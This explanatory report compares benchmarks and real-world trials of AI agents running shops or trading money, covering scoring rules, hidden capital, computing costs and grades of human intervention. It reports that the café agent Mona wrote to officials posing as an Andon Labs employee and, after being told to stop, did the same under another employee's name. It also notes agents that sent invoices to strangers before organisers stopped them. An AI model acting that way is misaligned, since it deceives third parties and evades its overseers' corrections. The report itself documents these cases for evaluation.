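Five businesses per model is a small sample, and one bad idea can change an average a lot. Without the funeral business, Fable's average loss would have been $128 instead of $203. The $54 gap between Fable and Neon is smaller than its standard error of about $83, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance. Astra's $113 lead over Fable isn't much larger than its standard error of $88. Only the $167 gap between Astra and Neon looks fairly reliable, at about three times its standard error. The medians give the same order as the averages,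 with losses of $64 for Astra, $134 for Fable and $273 for Neon.

The finding that no business made a profit is stronger. If each business had had an independent 20% chance of making a profit, all fifteen would have failed to do so only about 3.5% of the time. The evidence for a single model is much weaker. Even if each of Fable's five businesses had had a 40% chance, all five would have failed about 8% of the time.

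The date may also have affected the results, because 30 November was Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest online shopping days in the United States. More people than usual were ready to buy, but large retailers were also competing for advertising space, which tends to make clicks more expensive. Several of the businesses have names that suggest Christmas products. Yet 94% of Fable's revenue came from funerals and building permits, which people need all year, so the season does not seem to have helped its sales much. Fable might have done better to avoid Christmas products entirely that week.

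The losses leave out computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish. At the $133 a day that Bottleneck Labs paid for each agent in its 72-hour trial, computing for fifteen businesses would have cost about $6,400 over 77 hours, bringing the total loss to about $9,200 instead of $2,742. This estimate is rough because the models were different and most of Bottleneck Labs' agents were idle for long stretches. Including computing could also change the ranking, because an agent that decides early to do nothing and stops thinking about it costs very little, while one that spends three days reconsidering that decision might cost as much as a busy one.

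Andon Labs concluded that the strongest models can't yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. Fable's figures support this if computing is free, since Fable would have nearly broken even with a human conversion rate. But at Bottleneck Labs' rate, computing for Fable's five businesses would have cost more than $2,000, about three times their revenue.

### How far this is Suleyman's test

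MMM-Bench resembles Suleyman's test more than a trading contest does. The agents had to think of something to sell, build a shop, find customers and deliver, all with real money. The rules were stricter than Suleyman's in one respect, because he allowed a person to approve decisions and sign documents.

The stake, however, was $1,000 instead of Suleyman's $100,000, and the agents had three days instead of a few months. To make a tenfold return in 77 hours, an agent would have to double its money every day. Reaching the million in the benchmark's name would require a thousandfold return. Failing to do either tells us almost nothing about whether an agent could turn $100,000 into $1 million in six months. The delivery rule also removed much of what Suleyman wanted to test, such as dealing with a manufacturer.

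More capital alone would not have helped. If Fable had spent $100,000 as productively as it spent its $1,711, it would have ended with about $41,000. It would probably have ended with less, because a limited number of people search for same-day funeral programmes each week.

More time might have helped a good deal. Rescheck Desk spent about $112 on each $79 order during its three days, but builders work on more than one house and could order again. If two of its four customers had come back once without another advertisement, revenue would have risen to $474 and the business would have made $24 before computing costs. A longer run would also let an agent drop the advertisements that don't work and collect reviews that persuade later visitors to buy.

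It would also test persistence. Andon Labs made its vending simulation a year long to find out whether agents stay coherent, and 77 hours is too short for that. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine in Anthropic's office had improved with time. But Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that an AI-run vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away all its stock. Customers may need more than three days to discover an agent's weaknesses and tell one another about them.

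The cost of computing would also become a larger problem, because an agent pays for it every day while a customer may order only once. At $133 a day, Rescheck Desk would need about 12 orders a week to cover computing alone, even if it spent nothing on advertising. It sold four reports in its 77 hours, a rate of about nine a week, and had to advertise to get them.

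## Rules for capital, human help and costs

The losses in MMM-Bench would probably more than triple if Andon Labs included computing, so a result depends partly on which costs the organisers count. They also choose how much money an agent starts with, what else it receives and how far people may help it, and the trials so far have differed on all of this:

| Trial | Stake | What the agent also receives | Time |
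|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's 2023 test | $100,000 | A person to approve, sign and open the bank account | "A few months" |
| Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | $500 | A vending machine and free restocking | One simulated year |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | $350 | A working app with 61 users, a computer, unlimited computing | 24 hours |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | $300 each | A computer, plus bank, Stripe and email accounts | 72 hours |
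| MMM-Bench | $1,000 per business | Bank, Stripe and email accounts, web hosting | 77 hours |
| Andon Market | $100,000 | A shop whose lease Andon Labs signed | Three-year lease |

An agent might fail under one set of rules and pass under another, so organisers should settle the rules before the agent starts and publish them with the result.

### A tenfold return on $500 or on $100,000

The phone-case agent has to sell 1,800 cases to turn $500 into $5,000, and 360,000 to turn $100,000 into $1 million. One popular post or a single wholesale customer might account for 1,800 sales, but selling 360,000 would take a large market and a factory that could keep up, and it would attract competitors. With the larger stake, though, the agent could pay the thousands of dollars that a mould for a new plastic product often costs, and it could survive a bad month.

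If the agent has to pay for its own computing, starting with a small stake becomes harder than starting with a large one. At $133 a day, six months of computing costs about $24,000. An agent with $100,000 would spend about a quarter of its stake, while an agent with $500 would run out of money on the fourth day unless it sold something quickly or switched to a cheaper model. A test with a few hundred dollars therefore makes sense mainly when the organisers pay for computing, but the result is then weak evidence of whether the agent could support itself.

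Organisers also have to decide which starting amount to use when calculating the return multiple. They should use the whole stake, because otherwise the agent could ignore the money it left idle and count only the bets that paid off. For example, an agent with $1,000 might spend $50 on one advertisement and take in $500. It took in ten times what it spent, but it now has $1,450, so its return multiple is 1.45. Debts should be subtracted from the final total, so an agent that holds $1 million but owes its factory $300,000 hasn't passed.

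### Hidden capital

Hidden capital is anything useful that an agent receives without paying for it from its stake. The agent in Bottleneck Labs' first trial had $350 and an app that somebody had already built and got into Apple's App Store. An agent without the app would have had to spend time and probably money to get that far.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes several less obvious kinds of human help. Andon Labs acted as the shop's wholesaler without telling the agent, so the agent didn't have to win over a real supplier. Its customers were Anthropic employees who could message it at work. One offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said it would keep the request in mind. The location also had a drawback, because employees could take a free Coke Zero from a fridge next to where the agent was selling it for $3.

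An agent can also receive hidden capital partway through a test. The second part of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that the shop could profit from engraved tungsten cubes much more easily after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine. If the shop didn't pay to use the machine, its profit on the cubes was overstated.

Where an asset has a market price, organisers can include it:

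adjusted multiple = (final money + final value of the assets) / (starting money + starting value of the assets).

Suppose an agent starts with $500 and a mailing list that would cost $2,000 to buy. It ends with $5,000, and the list is still worth $2,000. The ordinary multiple, which counts only cash, is 10. The adjusted multiple, which includes the list's value at the start and end, is 7,000 ÷ 2,500 = 2.8. For a borrowed computer, it would be simpler to charge the agent rent.

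An organiser's fame is harder to price, because some people visit Andon Market after reading about it, and no ordinary gift shop could buy that coverage. Organisers could run a second business with the same model under an unfamiliar name and compare the sales. MMM-Bench came close to this, since its businesses had their own names. All 12 of their sales came through Google Ads, so Andon Labs' fame probably contributed very little.

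### What banks and company law require

Some human help is unavoidable. Qu and colleagues note that an agent has trouble using ordinary banks because it has no identity as a natural person. American banks must verify their customers' identities, and for a company's account they generally ask about the people who own or control it. Delaware, where many American companies register, also requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person.

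In Sweden, many official websites ask users to log in with BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to a particular person. According to an Andon Labs account quoted by Willison (2026), Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, obtained a permit for outdoor seating through a police website that didn't ask for BankID. So an agent can sometimes deal with officials directly if nobody checks its identity.

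Some companies now sell services that reduce the paperwork. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, an advertisement from Meow, Arvanaghi (2026) announces that an agent can set up a company and open its bank account within one conversation with its owner. Meow supplied the bank accounts in Bottleneck Labs' trials. By default, its agents cannot move money on their own. The owner decides which kinds of payment to allow and sets daily limits. Organisers who use such an account should publish these settings, because an agent limited to $200 a day couldn't order $10,000 of stock from a factory, however good its plan.

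The person who signs for an agent also takes on some risk. Qu and colleagues point out that the law doesn't treat software as responsible for its actions, so liability usually falls on whoever developed, deployed or operated it. Few people would sign a contract under those conditions without reading it, and they may then refuse, so it is difficult to have a human proxy who only signs. Organisers could list acceptable reasons for refusing in advance, such as illegality or danger to customers, and count every refusal.

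Qu and colleagues discuss giving agents limited legal personality, so that a court could fine an agent or make it carry insurance. That might remove the need for a signature, but they warn that developers could use it to escape blame.

### Carrying out an order and making a decision

An agent operates unsupervised if no human decides what it sells, buys, charges or says. People can still carry out tasks the agent orders. When Andon Market needed painting, Luna found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them afterwards, according to blooloop. This was unsupervised because Luna decided to hire the painters and directed their work.

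Petersson said Luna has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, but Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' staff still approve significant purchases. Luna's post, *On Running a Real Business*, lists the bank account and procurement among the things it controls, but that control is only partial if staff can refuse its larger orders.

A person's refusal to complete a purchase can greatly change an agent's financial result. A customer at one of the office vending machines copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. Andon Labs lost nothing, because a person still had to complete each purchase and no order went through. If the agent had been able to buy ten laptops at $1,000 each, it would have lost $9,950 on the sale, more than most of the seven machines can have taken in sales.

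The definition needs some common sense when an agent employs people. A shop assistant decides what to say to every customer, and a strict reading would count that as a human decision. It seems fairer to allow this if the agent has delegated those conversations. But an assistant who put up price tags after the agent had forbidden them, as happened at Andon Market, would still count as overruling the agent.

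### Six grades of intervention

An intervention is any act by the organisers that changes what the agent does, or what happens to its money, during the test. These grades describe how much people contribute:

| Grade | What people do |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Legal signature | Sign, open an account or prove an identity, without changing the plan |
| Paid labour ordered by the agent | Carry out work the agent chose and pays for |
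| Advice | Give information or opinions that the agent can ignore |
| Correction | Block, change or overrule a decision |
| Rescue | Undo the results of a failure, or restore lost money or control |

The first three grades of human help are compatible with unsupervised operation, unlike correction and rescue. Advice is harder to classify because the agent still makes the decision, yet a good hint can help it more than any number of signatures.

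Project Vend's second phase has clear examples of both advice and rescue. The shop's agent and the CEO agent above it were ready to fix a price in advance for 400 pounds of onions to be bought in January. They cancelled after a staff member told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. This was advice, because the agents made the final decision. Another time, a customer convinced the shop's agent that an employee named Mihir had been elected its chief executive. This required a rescue, in which the people running the project took control back from him.

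Placing each trial by the highest grade it is known to have reached gives this:

| Trial | Highest grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 and CEO-Bench | None | The software simulates everyone else |
| Alpha Arena | None | The models traded without human help |
| MMM-Bench | At least legal signature | Andon Labs supplied the accounts, and the agents still asked for help |
| Bottleneck Labs, 24 hours | Paid labour | The agent hired people to test its app |
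| AI Village | Advice | Viewers and organisers made suggestions |
| Project Vend, first phase | Advice | Staff answered questions and pointed out mistakes |
| Bottleneck Labs, 72 hours | Correction | The organisers voided invoices and stopped two agents |
| DX Terminal Pro | Correction | Owners could change their agents' settings |
| Andon Market | Correction | Staff approved large purchases and put up price tags |
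| Stockholm café | Correction | Andon Labs told Mona to stop using employees' names |
| Truth Terminal | Correction | Ayrey selected posts and controlled the wallet |
| Project Vend, second phase | Rescue | Staff removed the false chief executive |

Suleyman's 2023 test would also allow correction, because it includes a human approver.

The highest grade is a crude measure. Truth Terminal and the 72-hour trial both have it, but Ayrey's choices affected much of what his bot published, while Bottleneck Labs mainly stopped two agents from doing more harm. A correction can also fail. According to PYMNTS, Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department as an Andon Labs employee because it reasoned that officials would answer a human name faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did the same under another employee's name.

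These grades also leave out help from strangers, such as the forum founder's agreement to post the agent's message in the 24-hour trial. Willison objects that such experiments waste the time of people who never agreed to take part. Organisers should at least record this help, and they could offer to pay for it.

### Charging agents for help

Andon Labs makes agents pay for some of its help. According to the Project Vend prompt, Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical labour, such as restocking or inspecting the machine, and answered questions for free. The fee gives an agent a reason to plan, because a visit to add three cans of soda may cost more than the cans earn. The fee also puts the cost of labour into the headline profit, where readers are more likely to notice it.

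The published prompt shows a placeholder instead of the amount, so it is unclear whether the fee covered the cost of the work. If Andon Labs charged $10 an hour for work that cost it $25, for example, it would have given the agent $15 of hidden capital for each hour of work.

Letting an agent ask people questions for free is reasonable in an experiment, since a confused agent that asks first may do less damage. But it is a problem in a scored test, because the agent pays nothing for the help that most affects its decisions. Organisers could charge for advice at the rate of an accountant or a lawyer, so that the agent has to decide whether an answer is worth the price.

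### One account in full

Suppose an agent sells $500 of goods that cost nothing to produce, such as downloadable designs. It spends $300 on advertising, uses $150 of computing that the organisers pay for, and needs six hours of human help worth $40 an hour:

| Item | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | +$500 | $500 |
| Advertising | −$300 | $200 (headline profit) |
| Computing | −$150 | $50 |
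| Six hours of help at $40 | −$240 | −$190 (full-cost profit) |

The full-cost profit counts all the human labour used, whether or not anyone charged the agent for it. In symbols,

full-cost profit = R − X − C − wH,

where R is revenue, X is the agent's own spending, C is the cost of computing the organisers paid for, w is the hourly wage and H is the number of hours. With these figures, the business could afford only 75 minutes of help before it made a loss (50 ÷ 40 = 1.25 hours). If it needed just one hour the next month and nothing else changed, it would make $10.

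Charging the agent for help changes its headline profit but not its full-cost profit. If the organisers had charged $10 an hour for the six hours, the agent would have paid $60 and its headline profit would have been $140. Subtracting $150 for computing and the remaining $180 of wages leaves a full-cost profit of −$190, as before. Full-cost profit is therefore better for comparing trials with different fees.

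Organisers still have to decide which hours of human work to count. Restocking and handling refunds count because they are part of running a shop, but studying the agent's behaviour for a research paper does not. Writing the agent's software is a business cost, and if fifty shops use the same software, each should be charged a fiftieth of it.

The test should charge for computing at the public price, because an AI company testing its own model may pay much less than a customer would. In the 72-hour trial, computing cost nearly eight times as much as everything the agents bought. Bottleneck Labs also published the models' token counts (274 million in and 7.2 million out), so readers can roughly recalculate the cost as prices fall.

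### When to stop

A test needs an end date that nobody can move after seeing the results. A week before the end of Alpha Arena, DeepSeek had more than doubled its money, but it finished with only 1.05 times its starting amount. An organiser free to stop early could have reported the higher figure.

Modest targets are easier to reach by luck. An agent that makes only fair bets has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching ten times its stake, but up to an 83% chance (1 ÷ 1.2) of being 20% ahead at some point. If the organisers could end the test at that moment, most agents with no skill could appear to succeed.

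Organisers should also define bankruptcy in advance. Project Vend's agent went bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, a simple rule that ignores money the agent owes. If Andon Market closed after four months, for example, it would still owe 32 months of rent on its lease unless the landlord found another tenant.

The rules should also cover equipment failures. During the 24-hour trial, the agent created a payment card but couldn't get its security code because Meow's card system was broken. Bottleneck Labs admits it hadn't tested this well enough. The agent then tried a second card but logged in with the wrong email address and found an empty wallet. A fair rule would give an agent extra time for the organisers' fault but not for its own mistake. Organisers who decide this only afterwards may be more generous to an agent they like.

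Testers will sometimes have to stop a run to protect other people, as Bottleneck Labs did when two of its agents sent invoices to strangers. They should still list any run they stop, with the balance at the time and the reason for stopping.

### Publishing every run and every intervention

Organisers should announce the number of runs in advance and publish all of them, including the failures. Andon Labs does this well in MMM-Bench by listing all fifteen businesses. Bottleneck Labs went further and let readers download the full record of all seven agents in its 72-hour trial.

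The organisers should also keep the agent's software the same during a run. In Project Vend's second phase, most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, but Anthropic had switched to newer models, rewritten the instructions, and added better tools and a second agent to manage the first. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases because it kept changing the set-up. That was reasonable for what it called a "free-form experiment", but it means nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the models. In a scored test, rewriting the prompt after a bad month counts as correction, so the organisers should then start a new run.

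A log of interventions would record who stepped in, when and for how long, what the agent was about to do, and what happened instead. The cost of a person's time can understate the value of their help. The warning about onions might have taken a minute, which costs 67 cents at $40 an hour, but it kept the business from making an illegal contract. Organisers could therefore also estimate what the agent would have lost without each correction, and subtract these losses to get a second, more pessimistic balance. That balance may be too low, since the agent might have noticed some of the mistakes itself.

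Ideally, someone who doesn't care whether the agent succeeds would keep the log of human help. Organisers who talk to an agent every day can easily forget a helpful remark.

### Human founders also hire help

The objection that strict rules about help test the wrong thing is mostly right, because people don't run businesses alone either. According to Fortune (2026), the US had 29.8 million businesses with no employees in 2022, with total revenue of about $1.7 trillion. That averages only about $57,000 each, and even these owners use accountants, delivery companies and online platforms. Larger businesses need staff. Finding a good painter and explaining what to paint are useful business skills, so a test that banned hiring would leave out part of what it is meant to measure.

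A founder has to choose helpers and pay them. A test's organisers often help the agent for free and without being asked, and they may want it to do well. A fair rule would let the agent buy any help it likes at the market price from people with no stake in the result, and would count free help from the organisers as an intervention.

That rule has a loophole, because an agent with $100,000 could hire an experienced shop manager and leave every decision to them. The agent would then be acting as an investor, and if the shop succeeded, it would deserve credit for choosing the manager but not for running the shop. The operation would also have human supervision, since the manager would decide what to sell and what to charge. Organisers could allow such runs but report them separately.

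Even a test of whether an agent could escape human control should not require complete isolation. The agent would have to manage without a sponsor, but it could still pay other people to help. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. A test that banned all human help would therefore underestimate how well an agent could support itself.

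## How the agents score against a tenfold return

None of the trials has followed all of these rules on capital, help and costs. But the starting and final sums are public for most of them, which is enough to compare their returns with the tenfold return that Suleyman's test requires.

Andon Labs reports that GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average final balance of $15,514.70 in Vending-Bench 2, or 31.0 times the starting balance. Gemini 4 Carbon's later average of $16,484 is 33.0 times the starting balance.

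In MMM-Bench, each model had $5,000 spread over five businesses. Subtracting the losses that Andon Labs lists gives:

- GPT-6.2 Astra: (5,000 − 447) ÷ 5,000 = 0.91
- Claude Fable 5.2: (5,000 − 1,013) ÷ 5,000 = 0.80
- Gemini 4 Neon: (5,000 − 1,282) ÷ 5,000 = 0.74

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each in real money to bet on Kalshi, an exchange where people trade contracts on future events such as elections and temperatures. All six lost money over 57 days. The best, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, finished with $8,398, or 0.84 times its starting money, and the worst, Grok 4.1 Fast, finished with $6,925, or 0.69 times.

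The table is in order of the highest multiple in each trial:

| Trial | Money | Stake | Length | Runs per model | Return multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulated | $500 | One year | 5 | 33.0 and 31.0 (two best averages) |
| CEO-Bench | Simulated | $1 million | 500 days | 3 | 12.6 (best run) |
| Alpha Arena, season 1.5 | Real | $10,000 | About two weeks | 4, under different rules | 1.35 (best account) |
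| Alpha Arena, season 1 | Real | $10,000 | 17 days | 1 | 1.22 (best), 0.37 (worst) |
| Wang's share trading in 2026 | Simulated | $100,000 | About ten months | Several | 1.08 (best average), 0.99 (worst) |
| KellyBench | Simulated | £100,000 | One football season | 5 | 0.92 (best average), 0.10 (worst) |
| MMM-Bench | Real | $1,000 per business | 77 hours | 5 businesses | 0.91, 0.80 and 0.74 |
| Prediction Arena | Real | $10,000 | 57 days | 1 | 0.84 (best), 0.69 (worst) |
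| Bottleneck Labs, seven agents | Real | $300 each | 72 hours | 1 | 0.83 (all seven together) |
| Bottleneck Labs, one agent | Real | $350 | 24 hours | 1 | 0.72 |
| DX Terminal Pro | Real | Varied | 21 days | One model, 3,505 accounts | 0.49 (median account) |

As far as the published accounts show, none of these multiples includes the cost of computing or of the organisers' labour. In Vending-Bench 2, charging GPT-6 Astra its $810 in model fees would only lower its multiple from 31.0 to 29.4. In the 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs, however, the seven agents' computing cost $2,800, more than their combined capital of $2,100. Charging them for it would reduce their multiple from 0.83 to (1,740.20 − 2,800) ÷ 2,100 = −0.50, leaving them in debt. At that rate, each agent's $300 would have paid for about 54 of the 72 hours if the agent spent it on nothing else.

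### Trials without a usable multiple

Andon Market's multiple of 0.62 after about four months is hard to interpret because it includes the cost of opening the shop but not the value of unsold stock or anything else the shop could resell. If Andon Labs paid the $26,000 computing bill separately, charging it to Luna would lower the multiple to 0.36.

Monthly figures are more useful for now. The shop sold about $6,250 of goods a month and used about $6,500 of computing, so it was losing money on its current business, whatever the stock is worth.

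The Stockholm café is even harder to score, because Andon Labs gave Mona a lease as well as a budget, as PYMNTS reports, and the known figures don't fit together well. Mona started with about $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left in May, a multiple below 0.24. But its first task list included a $13,000 deposit. If that came out of the budget and is refundable, adding it back raises the multiple to as much as 0.86. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation*, a secondary summary, reports that Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before GPT replaced it, which would make the multiple 0.71. Because the model changed, a multiple for the whole year would also describe two different agents.

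Full accounts for both businesses would have to show stock, deposits, unpaid bills and the rent still owed. Until Andon Labs publishes them, each month's profit after all costs is a better measure, though it is only partly known.

The AI Village's fundraising agents have no multiple because they risked no capital. If the organisers had given them $1 for a web address, the $1,984 they raised in 2025 would have been a multiple of 1,984, but that figure would reflect the price of the address more than the agents' ability. The money also went to charities, so the agents couldn't reinvest it. The cost of raising each dollar would be a fairer measure, and the organisers could calculate it from the computing bill and their own hours.

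### The distance to ten

Grok 4.20's best account in Alpha Arena had the highest final return with real money. It finished at 1.35 times its starting balance, a gain of 34.59% according to Sina. The same gain on Suleyman's $100,000 would be a profit of $34,590, or 3.8% of the $900,000 profit he asks for.

That is slightly unfair to an agent that reinvests its profits, since its later gains would be larger. A tenfold return takes about 3.3 doublings, and Grok's account grew by 0.43 doublings, which is 13% of the way.

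A few accounts in DX Terminal Pro may have done better, because memecoins can rise very quickly and there were thousands of accounts, but the researchers reported the median. Another model, DeepSeek, did better for a while. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* gives its balance as $22,031 after nine days of Alpha Arena's first season, a multiple of 2.2 that had fallen to 1.05 eight days later.

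These are all trading results, which Suleyman's original test excludes. Among the agents in the table that tried to sell something for real money, GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result for a model, 0.91, and it sold nothing. Its best single business ended at 0.98 because it spent only $18. On this evidence, agents that try to sell to real customers haven't yet reached a multiple of 1, so it is too early to ask how long they need to get from 1 to 10.

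### Comparing one trial with another

GPT-5.6 Sol took part in four of these trials, and its results in three of them depended heavily on the test. Its multiple was 19.2 in Vending-Bench 2, an average of 3.8 in CEO-Bench, and 0.72 in Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*. The customers, stake, time allowed and tools all differed, so nobody can tell from these figures how much each one mattered.

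Zhang and colleagues offer a cleaner comparison, in which the same six models traded with real money for four weeks on both Kalshi and a rival exchange, Polymarket. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The choice of market affected the result far more than the choice of model did. On Kalshi the models had to choose from a fixed list of 29 kinds of contract, while on Polymarket they could search the whole exchange. The wider choice may have helped them, or Polymarket's prices may have been more favorable.

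Grok 4.1 Fast, which had finished last on Kalshi, had the best of the six Polymarket accounts. It made no trades there and kept a multiple of exactly 1. A multiple slightly below 1 can therefore mean that an agent traded sensibly or that it did very little. Similarly, the agent in Bottleneck Labs' first trial earned nothing, and its multiple of 0.72 came entirely from money it had never used.

Results also depend on how much risk the rules allow. Prediction Arena banned borrowing and capped each market at 15% of a model's account, while Alpha Arena's first season allowed bets of 20 times a model's own money. This difference probably explains much of why Alpha Arena's results ranged from 0.37 to 1.22 and Prediction Arena's only from 0.69 to 0.84. According to Sina, Nof1 also found that small changes in the wording of the prompt could sharply alter how often a model traded and how much it staked.

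A tenfold return on $100,000 also needs a much larger market than one on $300. CEO-Bench is the only trial in the table where an agent made a tenfold return on a stake of $100,000 or more, and its market was simulated.

CEO-Bench's 12.6 is also the best of three runs, while the Vending-Bench 2 figures are averages of five. Chen and colleagues report that another of Claude Fable 5's runs went bankrupt, but they don't give the third run's final balance. Counting the bankruptcy as zero, the average multiple must lie between 4.2, if the third run also ended with nothing, and 8.4, if it matched the best run. So Fable 5 passes the tenfold mark on its best run but not on average, and no other model in CEO-Bench averaged above 4.

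Comparing models within one trial is safer because the rules and dates are the same, but a single run is still weak evidence. In Prediction Arena, second and third place finished $49 apart, or half a percentage point. Wang's repeated runs of one model differed by an average of 5.2 points, so the order of second and third is close to meaningless. The 15-point gap between first and last is more likely to reflect a real difference. The ranking also depended on the end date. Grok 4.20 was leading with 0.96 after 34 days but finished second with 0.80.

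Andon Labs has started to address the lack of repeated runs. According to ZenML, the lab copies a real business into a simulation as a "digital clone", which researchers can run many times. This would allow five runs from the same real starting point, though the customers would again be simulated.

### Why yearly rates mislead

It is tempting to put a three-day trial and a year-long one on the same footing by converting both to yearly rates. If an agent has a multiple of M after d days and goes on growing at the same rate, its multiple after a year is

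M^(365/d).

Annualizing returns from short trials gives absurd results. DeepSeek multiplied its $10,000 by 2.2 in nine days. At that rate, it would have about $800 quadrillion after a year, thousands of times the annual output of the world economy. In a three-day trial with simulated money, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.02% on Polymarket, a rate that would multiply its money by about 1,200 in a year. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.06% over the same three days, and at that rate $10,000 would shrink to less than three cents in a year.

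Annualizing a three-day return magnifies luck along with skill. Zhang and colleagues warn that ordinary market movements can shift returns by 5% in either direction over three days. Annualized, that is anything from 0.002 to 378 times the starting money. A model with no skill could score anywhere in that range, including a tenfold return.

The forecast also depends on which account is used. Over the same two weeks in season 1.5, Grok 4.20's best account grew at a rate that would multiply its stake by ten in under four months. Its four accounts together gained 12.11%, a rate that would take more than nine months. The other three accounts alone would need almost two years.

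Jim Moran, who writes the Flat Circle blog, thinks most AI trading contests are too short and noisy for firm conclusions, according to ThinkAdvisor. A longer contest would reduce the role of luck. Moran also expects the same agents to do better inside a good hedge fund, with better research and faster trading, but a longer public contest would not test that.

For shops, the assumption of steady growth is wrong even when luck plays no part, because a business pays to set itself up at the start and may earn the money back months later. GPT-6.2 Astra finished 77 hours with 0.91 times its starting money. At that rate, $1,000 would shrink to about two cents in a year, but most of the loss was spending on advertising, which an agent can stop.

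Estimating a short run's return from a long one is also unreliable. Fable 5's best run in CEO-Bench multiplied its money by 12.6 in 500 days. At a steady growth rate, it would have had about 1.29 times its starting money after 50 days. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days and told the models so, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with.
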